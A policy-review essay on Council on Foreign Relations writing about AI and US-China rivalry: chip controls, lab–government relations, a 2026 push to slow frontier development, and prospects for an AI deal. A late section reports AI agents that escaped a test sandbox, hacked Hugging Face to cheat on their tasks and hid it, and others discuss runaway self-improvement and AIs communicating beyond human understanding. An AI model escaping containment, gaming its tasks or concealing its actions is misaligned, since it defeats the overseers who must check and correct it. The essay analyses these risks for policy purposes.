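- **Is the objective clear, and does the tool address that particular risk?**
- **Can it work?** This depends on legal powers, competent staff, allied support and how easily the target can find substitutes.
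- **Do the benefits outweigh the costs?** The costs include retaliation, higher prices and lost innovation.

An answer of "no" should make officials hesitate, but it does not rule anything out. The first question can also be read broadly, because the members' examples of what investors may neglect include "advanced high-value manufacturing", which could cover a large part of industry.

In AI, they worried about supplies rather than capital, since private investors had put $109 billion into American AI in 2024. The United States gets about 70 percent of its rare earths from China and nearly all of the heavy ones, as well as 30 percent of its printed circuit boards and at least 60 percent of certain chemicals used to make chips.

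They also estimated that the Chinese government had spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over ten years, more than three times what the US government had spent. This figure is hard to check, because the endnote attributes it only to a "high-level analysis" that draws on McKinsey's research. The members also compared American AI investment in 2024 with $98 billion for China, but the article they cite gives the Chinese figure as the high end of a forecast for 2025.

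Most of the AI money the members asked for would go to less prominent suppliers. About $3 billion would help build up to fifty chemical plants, and $900 million would cover up to 35 percent of the cost of factories that assemble circuit boards for AI servers. Congress would also extend a tax credit to makers of substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its board. The members expected about $4.5 billion in incentives to attract $20 billion of private investment and support up to 37,000 jobs, or about $120,000 in incentives per job.

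The task force's other AI proposals concerned export controls, which had outgrown the government's ability to enforce them. The Commerce Department bureau responsible had 190 enforcement agents and analysts, three of them in China and Hong Kong, to cover more than 32 million exports a year of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its largest fine, $300 million, was less than the revenue from the illegal sales it punished. The task force wanted fines of up to twice the revenue from such sales, penalties for banks that knowingly help violators, and fewer controls overall. It warned that controls "can at best slow an adversary, but only temporarily".

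Laura Tyson, an economist at Berkeley, was the only member to add a separate view. She wanted more emphasis on federal funding for basic research, which the 2019 task force had put at the centre of its plan, and she objected to the deep cuts in the current budget.

The week after publication, Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, the Quincy Institute, accused the members of recommending subsidies from which they stood to gain. *Booming tech sector wants govt intervention for 'national security'* pointed out that Lockheed gets 73 percent of its revenue from the US government. The membership list describes Thomas Donilon as a former national security adviser, though he is also vice chairman of BlackRock, which is investing billions in AI infrastructure. The list includes Michèle Flournoy's consultancy but not her seat on the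 board of the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

The task force disclosed both roles in the biographies at the back of the report, and its members take part as individuals. But disclosing an interest doesn't remove it, and the charge is stronger than the magazine made it. Dell sells AI servers, and its supply chain chief sat on a task force that proposed grants for assembling the circuit boards in those servers. Taiclet co-chaired a group that also recommended quicker approval of foreign arms sales, embassy "deal teams" to promote them, and export financing for defence goods. These proposals may be good policy, and companies know where supply chains are weak. Even so, readers who want a neutral estimate of how much public money is needed will need a second source.

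### The case for chip controls

The Council's China Strategy Initiative is its main centre for work on the rivalry with Beijing. Its director, Rush Doshi, worked on China and Taiwan for Biden's National Security Council. But the Council's most detailed argument about AI and China comes from Chris McGuire, its senior fellow for China and emerging technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire spent a decade as a civil servant at the State Department and also served on Biden's National Security Council staff. He is therefore defending a policy of the administration he served.

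On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far stronger AI chip than any the United States had previously approved for export there. One reason was the belief that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was catching up despite export controls, so the controls only reduced Nvidia's sales. A week later, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that this was false. He compared the two companies by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the performance of each chip. To avoid underestimating Huawei, he assumed its output was twice the highest public estimate.

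| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips (high estimate) | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 4 million | about 2% |

In 2025 Huawei made 18 percent as many chips as Nvidia. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful, but a fifth of its output was an older generation, so its average advantage was closer to four times. Dividing 18 by four gives the table's figure of roughly 5 percent for Huawei's total computing power relative to Nvidia's. By 2027 Huawei would make four chips for every ten of Nvidia's, but Nvidia's best would be seventeen times as powerful, and Huawei's share would fall to about 2 percent. Export controls hold Huawei back by denying Chinese factories the tools to make more advanced chips. Under Huawei's own published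 plans, its 2026 chips would be less powerful than its best 2025 chip.

McGuire then considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally and each put its share in one place, each could build a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest then operating.

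Later estimates support him on production. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output for the year at 750,000 of its newest chips, which together provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

China's access to chips also depends on more than its own production. McGuire acknowledges that Chinese companies can legally rent American chips through the cloud, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates those dies to about a million Nvidia H100s, chips similar to the H200 but with slower memory. That is more than a year of Huawei's production in McGuire's high estimate, though some of the same dies probably went into the chips he counted.

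The best counterargument is in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from twelve to fourteen, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening the controls. If China can stay this close with so much less computing power, then holding back chips may cost American companies sales without giving the United States much of a lead. Tom's Hardware used McGuire's own numbers to suggest that the rationale for controls weakens if Huawei can't catch up. That objection is easier to answer, because according to McGuire the controls are the reason Huawei can't catch up.

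Amodei had replied to the first objection in his talk at the Council. He said the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so he expected cheap and capable Chinese models. But companies respond by spending more, because a better model is worth more to them, and at any moment whoever has more chips can train the better model. McGuire adds that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. He put the American lead at seven months at the start of 2026. Nobody can observe how close China would be without the controls, so the narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, but it is evidence against the claim that a large lead in chips guarantees a large lead in models.

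The Council's own fellows have raised these doubts. In 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, its senior fellow for international economics, questioned McGuire on the podcast *The Spillover*, in an episode called *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*.

### Governments and the companies they depend on

McGuire counts Nvidia's output as an American asset. Adam Segal, who wrote the Council's technology task force reports of 2019 and 2022, is less sure that the United States government can count on what American companies control. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), he describes the United States and China as the two dominant countries in AI. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to secure part of the supply chain, or to gain as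 much from using AI as others do from inventing it. Segal doubts they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

Within the United States, power has moved to companies. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, about a thirtieth of what private investors put in during 2024. The labs understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut weaker countries off from their technology in a dispute over taxes or content. Segal borrows Ian Bremmer's idea that such companies exercise a form of sovereignty, and adds that a lab that built superintelligence might be able to seize power.

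Segal's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. The government could neither persuade the company to accept its terms nor easily do without it. Segal argues that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command, and that its stable relationship with companies is an advantage.

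Segal wants a "productive and predictable" balance between companies and the state, but most of his advice is for the state. He says it should build good relations with the labs, keep regulation friendly to innovation and avoid politicising the relationship. This would help prevent another fight like the one with Anthropic, but it offers little protection against the danger he takes most seriously, a lab too powerful to control. Protecting against that would require some way to inspect or stop the lab.

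Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in Biden's White House, had proposed clearer terms a few months earlier. In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), published in *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that private money alone can no longer keep the United States ahead. AI companies need three things that only the government can provide or make possible:

- **Electricity.** By Anthropic's estimate, American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about what Argentina uses.
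- **Foreign talent.** A Georgetown study found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad.
- **Protection from spies.** A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, avoids the cost of training it.

In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and help officials understand it well enough to judge its risks. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from the bargain and supplied the electricity estimate. The bargain also depends on the government and companies agreeing on acceptable uses. Buchanan and Collins relied on guardrails in a Biden memorandum of October 2024, which Trump had not repealed when they wrote, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that these had settled little about which uses were acceptable.

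### Is there a race?

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, thinks Buchanan and Collins's picture of a lead that the United States could lose is too simple. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), also in *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that the contest has no single finish line. The two countries compete over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons, and success in one area does not automatically bring success in the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China's about 10 percent, but the best Chinese models are already nearly as good for everyday jobs such as translation or routine coding. Kahl expects the United States to lead in advanced services and China to do well in cheaper models and AI-powered machines. He concludes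 that Washington should prepare for a long competition and work with Beijing on shared dangers.

Both essays count computing power as America's main advantage and raise concerns about selling chips to China. They disagree about how far a lead in one area carries over to others. Kahl is probably right if AI improves steadily and rivals can copy each advance. But if AI systems start building much better successors, the country with the best models might use them to design better robots, weapons and chips, and the separate contests could become one.

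Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman build their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) around this uncertainty. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a while, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is really racing to build the most advanced systems. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and a policy that is wise in one may be wasteful in another.

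For example, if superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them. The controls are nearly useless if copying is easy because China has built its own chips, but they still gain some time if it is easy because spies steal models. Investing in areas such as energy, basic research, skilled immigrants and manufacturing makes sense in most of the worlds.

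This is a useful way to expose hidden assumptions, but identifying safe investments is the easy part. Deciding whether to race or hold back is harder because it still depends on which world one is in, and one world can turn into another. In one of them, the United States approaches superintelligence while China is not racing, which would let Washington slow down for safety. Sullivan and Feldman admit that China would probably begin racing overnight once the United States reached superintelligence.

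The Council's fellows gave different answers to the first question in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). McGuire thought the world could be entering an "AI takeoff". Michael Horowitz considered superintelligence unlikely and expected wider adoption of AI to matter more. Jessica Brandt, who works on technology and national security, compared the competition to a decathlon.

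### Influence and its limits

The Council has plenty of access to government. Hillman advised Commerce Secretary Raimondo in 2023 and 2024, and the task force that she co-chaired and he wrote for proposed a new Economic Security Center in her old department. McGuire came to the Council from government, Fick went from a Council task force to the State Department, and Horowitz left the Council for the Pentagon and later returned. Fellows also testify before Congress, though an invitation shows only that a committee wanted to hear from them.

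There is much less proof that the Council had an effect, and the best of it concerns people rather than publications. Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities when the department revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Fick's State Department strategy included his task force's idea of a coalition. In both cases an author gained the authority to act on his own views, and he might well have done so without the Council.

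McGuire's argument spread widely but did not prevail. The technology press reported his figures, and David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, also says that Nvidia's advantage could reach seventeen times by 2027, though anyone could work that out from the two companies' published plans. The government had just decided to sell the H200 when McGuire explained why it should not. The 2025 task force presented its AI proposals as additions to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. This probably made officials more willing to read them, but it makes it hard to tell whether a later policy came from the task force or from the plan.

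Some critics object less to the Council's particular proposals than to the premise that AI is a national security race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. They point out that, in its name, Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies, then issued a plan called "Winning the Race" that promised to remove barriers to innovation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies invoke China to win military contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told the magazine that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. On this view, a think tank that keeps describing AI as a contest helps make safety rules look like a handicap, whatever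 its fellows say about safety.

Defenders can answer that the rivalry is real however companies use it, since China's armed forces are adopting AI and Chinese operators have used it in cyberattacks. The race argument also doesn't always serve industry, because it is the main argument for chip controls, and Buchanan and Collins blame heavy industry lobbying for the partial removal of those controls. McGuire expects attempts to regulate AI in the United States to struggle if Chinese companies close the gap, so a secure lead might let Washington be more careful.

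That last argument works only if a government uses its lead to be careful. The United States was ahead in January 2025, when Trump revoked the reporting rules, so the recent evidence favors the critics. Their suggestion that security is merely a pretext is weaker. In the Council's latest *Preventive Priorities Survey* (2025), more than six hundred foreign policy experts rated a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on critical American infrastructure as moderately likely in 2026 and high in impact.

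## From spring 2026: loss of control, slowing down and a deal with China

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. By September the heads of the leading American AI companies were asking for development to slow down. The Council's fellows had mostly written about AI as something states would use against one another, but during those months several turned to the risk of people losing control of it and to whether China would help prevent that.

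### Mallaby on DeepMind and the "AI trilemma"

Sebastian Mallaby, the fellow who had questioned Chris McGuire's case for chip controls, came to the subject by writing *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Demis Hassabis. Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 and now runs it as part of Google. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with him, according to the Council's announcement of the book.

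Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture where Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI would be smarter than people and might threaten them. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis made the sale conditional on a ban on military use of the technology and oversight by an ethics committee independent of Google's management. Google backed out of the independent oversight. Hassabis fought for it in secret from 2016 to 2019, in an effort called Project Mario, and lost. Google now supplies AI to American national security agencies. Mallaby told this story to the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* (2026), adding that he learned of Project Mario from other people's leaks and that Hassabis's general counsel tried to stop him from publishing it.

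After ChatGPT's success, Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime", according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He now argues that staying at Google lets him have a say when safety is at stake. Mallaby finds this flimsy, but doubts that resigning would help, because the other labs would carry on. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026) summarises the book as concluding that competition overrides personal commitments to safety. But Google refused independent oversight years before ChatGPT started the commercial race, which suggests that ordinary corporate reluctance to give up control also explains part of the failure.

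Mallaby made his policy argument in *The AI Trilemma*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum and published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. They write that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that each goal can interfere with the others. Mallaby set out his remedies in a June interview that the Council released as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation* (2026).

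For safety, he wants a federal body to test every frontier model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and to block any that would help someone build a bioweapon or attack a dam. Like Anderljung and Scharre, he thinks regulators could enforce this by monitoring large clusters of chips, and that only political will has been missing. Without such a body, the Trump administration improvised. It took control of who could use Mythos, allowed a wider release and then, in June, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. It gave no such order to OpenAI, which had a comparable hacking model.

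For the public, Mallaby suggests investment accounts holding shares in AI companies, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and a shift in taxes from labour to capital. He does not expect mass unemployment, but he wants the government to act before AI causes a political backlash like the one against trade. By his figures, competition from Chinese imports eliminated only about two million American jobs over twelve years, yet it turned the country's politics against trade.

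The tax proposal fits poorly with the rest of Mallaby's argument. It is meant to make companies replace workers a little more slowly, but he also believes that the country that puts AI to work fastest across its economy will win the competition. He seems to have chosen a compromise between two of his goals, which is reasonable but doesn't resolve the trilemma.

Mallaby's faith in adoption also explains why he doubts a sudden leap to superintelligence, an idea he calls the "singularity delusion". Many people at Anthropic, he says, believe that the first model able to write its own successor will start a process so fast that nobody else can catch up. He answers that companies and armies will still have to settle who is liable for mistakes, whether customers consent to the use of their data and how much supervision a system needs. They will also need data centres and electricity. These are good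 reasons to doubt that the first lab to reach such a model could quickly transform an economy or win a war, but they are less relevant to an accident inside the lab.

### Goldstein's warning

Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow who used to work at the technology investment firm Silver Lake, was far more alarmed. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), he responded to Anthropic's June 4 report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help.

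Anthropic reported that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code. The length of the tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. The company warned that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors "until we lose control of them". It said that slowing down would probably be good if possible, but that a meaningful slowdown would have to involve several leading labs in more than one country.

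Goldstein thought this understated the danger. He added four predictions, and acknowledged that Anthropic's report did not discuss them:

- Self-improving AI could design biological and chemical weapons that no human has thought of.
- Cyber weapons could invent and alter their own attacks as they went, and break into military command systems.
- AI systems could communicate with one another in ways that people cannot follow.
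- The time needed for each advance could shrink from months to seconds.

The last of these is the hardest to believe. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips running for weeks, and better code would shorten that time but not eliminate it. Anthropic's figures also describe engineers working with AI, and writing more code does not necessarily speed up research in proportion. Goldstein's worry about systems that people cannot follow rests on fewer assumptions, since developers already struggle to explain how their models reach an answer.

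He also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, so the company asking for restraint was helping one side compete.

### LEAD AI and the governance of AI in use

Kat Duffy's program, LEAD AI, starts from what happens once organisations use AI. Its web page, *Lead AI*, states that "AI deployment is foreign policy". The program brings together executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups to find uses of AI that strengthen democratic principles. It examines what trustworthy use looks like in practice, whether trustworthiness could set American AI apart from foreign competitors, what large-scale adoption means for national security, and which new forms of governance the technology needs. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund it.

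Duffy has criticized the Trump administration for "starving science", and she has written with Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi. Nguyen and Madhulika Srikumar have argued that nobody can yet monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, at the scale on which people are starting to use them. That problem connects the program's interest in deployment with the fear of losing control. However, rules for deployment do not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, and this had already happened by the time the labs called for a slowdown.

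### A slowdown that nobody has to join

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the improvement of the best models. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official on a one-year fellowship at the Council, explained why in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026).

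Martin gave most weight to an incident that summer, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. The agents concealed what they were doing. No customer had to adopt them before they caused trouble, so the slow adoption that reassures Mallaby offered no protection. Anthropic had also reported attempts to use Claude for research that could aid bioweapons. More scientists were issuing warnings, and more of the public was seeing for itself how powerful AI had become.

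He thinks the labs talk about pacing because they consider a permanent pause hopeless. They assume that someone will eventually invent any technology that can be invented. A slower pace might at least give people time to work out safeguards.

Martin describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If two labs both slow down, they gain time to make their models safer and neither loses ground. If only one slows down, the other takes its customers and investors. So each lab keeps going, even though both would rather slow down together. Money adds to the pressure to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcement.

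In a textbook prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even when it is sure the other will hold back, so only a penalty can change its behaviour. But Martin also says that neither lab wants to slow down "without some assurance" about its rival, which suggests an easier problem. If the labs would honour a slowdown once they could check on each other, inspectors might be enough.

By October Martin was emphasizing penalties more. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Martin judged the accord by the standard he had used at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments for security reasons. By law, the committee's agreements with companies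 must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement.

The accord contains sensible ideas, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. But its signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. That clause could still matter, because Amodei had asked for relief from antitrust law so that labs could cooperate on safety, and Trump's signature might signal that the government would tolerate such cooperation. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies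 define their own oversight.

Martin proposes changing the companies' costs. Pacing means moving money, staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them more obedient and easier to understand. A company will do this only if a dollar spent on safety earns as much as a dollar spent on capability, or if safety failures cost more than falling behind. The labs have little money to spare. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

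This explains why a pledge is unlikely to slow anyone down, but someone still has to impose consequences. Martin's old committee could insist on binding terms because a statute gave it power over the deals it reviewed. No American agency has comparable power over training AI models, so his remedy probably depends on Congress.

### When would China agree to a deal?

A law that slowed only American labs would leave Chinese labs free to catch up. McGuire, who argues for chip controls as a way to keep China behind, addressed this problem on the day Xi Jinping visited the White House. He was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), he accepts that the two countries will eventually need an agreement to stop either from deploying a dangerous model, but considers one "exceedingly unlikely" for now.

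McGuire puts American labs six months to a year ahead. Both governments regard leadership in AI as vital, and China still believes it can win. The United States would not sign away its lead, and China would not accept limits that kept it in second place. According to McGuire, rivals have made such agreements over a critical technology only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win.

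| Treaty | What it did | How McGuire explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (1963) and Threshold Test Ban (1974) | Put the same limits on both sides' nuclear tests | Both had already tested extensively |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze missile numbers, leaving the Soviet Union with more | It left warheads per missile unlimited, where the United States led |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Put the same cap on both sides' missile defences | American technology was better, but the Soviets had deployed more |
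| SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010) | Set equal caps on missiles and bombers | The two sides were at parity |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | The Soviet Union could no longer afford the race |

McGuire's model is the 1987 treaty, under which the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers and the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 283 launchers. The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans were ahead. It was the first major arms control treaty to rely on binding, intrusive inspections. McGuire says the Soviet Union accepted these terms because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided his country could not keep up, particularly with American advances in missile defence and precision weapons.

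McGuire therefore recommends that Washington talk to Beijing about AI risks now, while taking steps to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up. He called this approach "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before an earlier summit that May. The chip controls he has long defended are the obvious way to apply that pressure.

His history is informative, but it draws on only a few cases from a single rivalry. Parity is also a loose category. SALT I and the missile defence treaty count as agreements between equals because the two sides had different advantages that offset each other. A negotiator could look for similar trades in AI.

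The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for McGuire. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000. Japan accepted inferiority although it was a rising power, and Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted equality with the United States. McGuire could reply that the treaty had five signatories rather than two, and that neither Japan nor Britain could afford to outbuild the Americans. But Japan had not given up its ambitions. It wanted to spend less on warships, and it obtained an American promise not to fortify bases such as Guam any further. A trailing power may therefore accept limits in exchange for something it values without conceding the contest. Still, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which supports McGuire's caution, and battleships were much easier to count than AI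 models are.

China Books Review's *Before parity* draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that serious talks on controlling AI will be possible only once China has comparable capabilities. Most of the treaties McGuire lists did come at parity, which is consistent with that argument. He prefers the other route because it would preserve the American lead, but that is a judgement about American interests that the treaty record cannot settle.

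It may also speed up the race. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only spur Chinese firms on. McGuire can partly answer this, because chip controls widen the gap by slowing China and don't require American labs to speed up. Timing is a bigger problem. Goldstein thought the dangerous breakthrough might be two years away, and nobody knows how long it would take to persuade Beijing that it had lost. If both sides expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage, China also has more reason to keep trying as the technology improves.

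Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) would instead use pressure to get a mutual deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they argue that Beijing will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to threaten China with "throttling". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea of a deal in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

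Mallaby would offer China some relief from the chip controls. He is less worried about a war between the superpowers, which deterrence prevented in the Cold War, than about criminals and terrorists. Chinese companies often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, as DeepSeek did with R1. In June he estimated that they were about eight months behind American companies. If one of them released a model like Mythos, any criminal group could download it.

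Mallaby proposes a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would track large clusters of chips, and nobody would release the most powerful models as open weights. Other countries that accepted the safety rules would get access to advanced models and their own means of switching them off. Goldsmith objected that such a regime would have to cover chips, data, know-how and private companies, and that no treaty could arrive in time. Mallaby replied that the United States has enough power over chips and data centres to make almost every country comply, except China. That reply addresses enforcement outside China better than it addresses speed, since by his own account the nuclear treaty came twelve years after the agreement on an inspection agency.

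### The talks of September and November

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted a quicker test of Chinese intentions. It did not expect a treaty in September, but thought the two governments should share their fears about loss of control and start discussing how to moderate the pace. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objected that McGuire was treating a dialogue on reducing risks as an arms control negotiation.

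The September summit produced an official AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember the meeting as "a fatal blunder".

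The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

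McGuire correctly predicted that there would be no deal. This only weakly supports his theory, because Trump did not seek limits on AI development and China therefore had no chance to refuse them.

### What 350 experts expected

Two months before the September summit, the Council published a survey of more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked them to predict how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 and how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be, using sliders from zero to one hundred.

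Most respondents expected governance to remain fragmented. The mean score for coherence was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80 percent chose a number below 50. Respondents disagreed about who would be able to build frontier AI. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors to be able to, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent gave answers near the middle. The difference matters for Mallaby and McGuire, because a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover much less of the danger if dozens of others could build the same systems.

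The experts then judged what might change their forecasts. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident or a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent. More than 60 percent thought an accident threatening national security or public safety would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and 43 percent said the same of a treaty. The Hugging Face breach offers an early comparison, though it was much less serious than the accidents they had in mind. It helped bring about the September debate, but the accord that followed was not binding.

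The Council chose people for their knowledge of AI, security, law and related subjects, so the percentages describe only the views of those who answered, not of experts in general. The split between "two to three" actors and "dozens" leaves out five or ten. The answer on treaties gives little indication of whether one is likely, since a binding international treaty would itself be a large step towards coherent governance.
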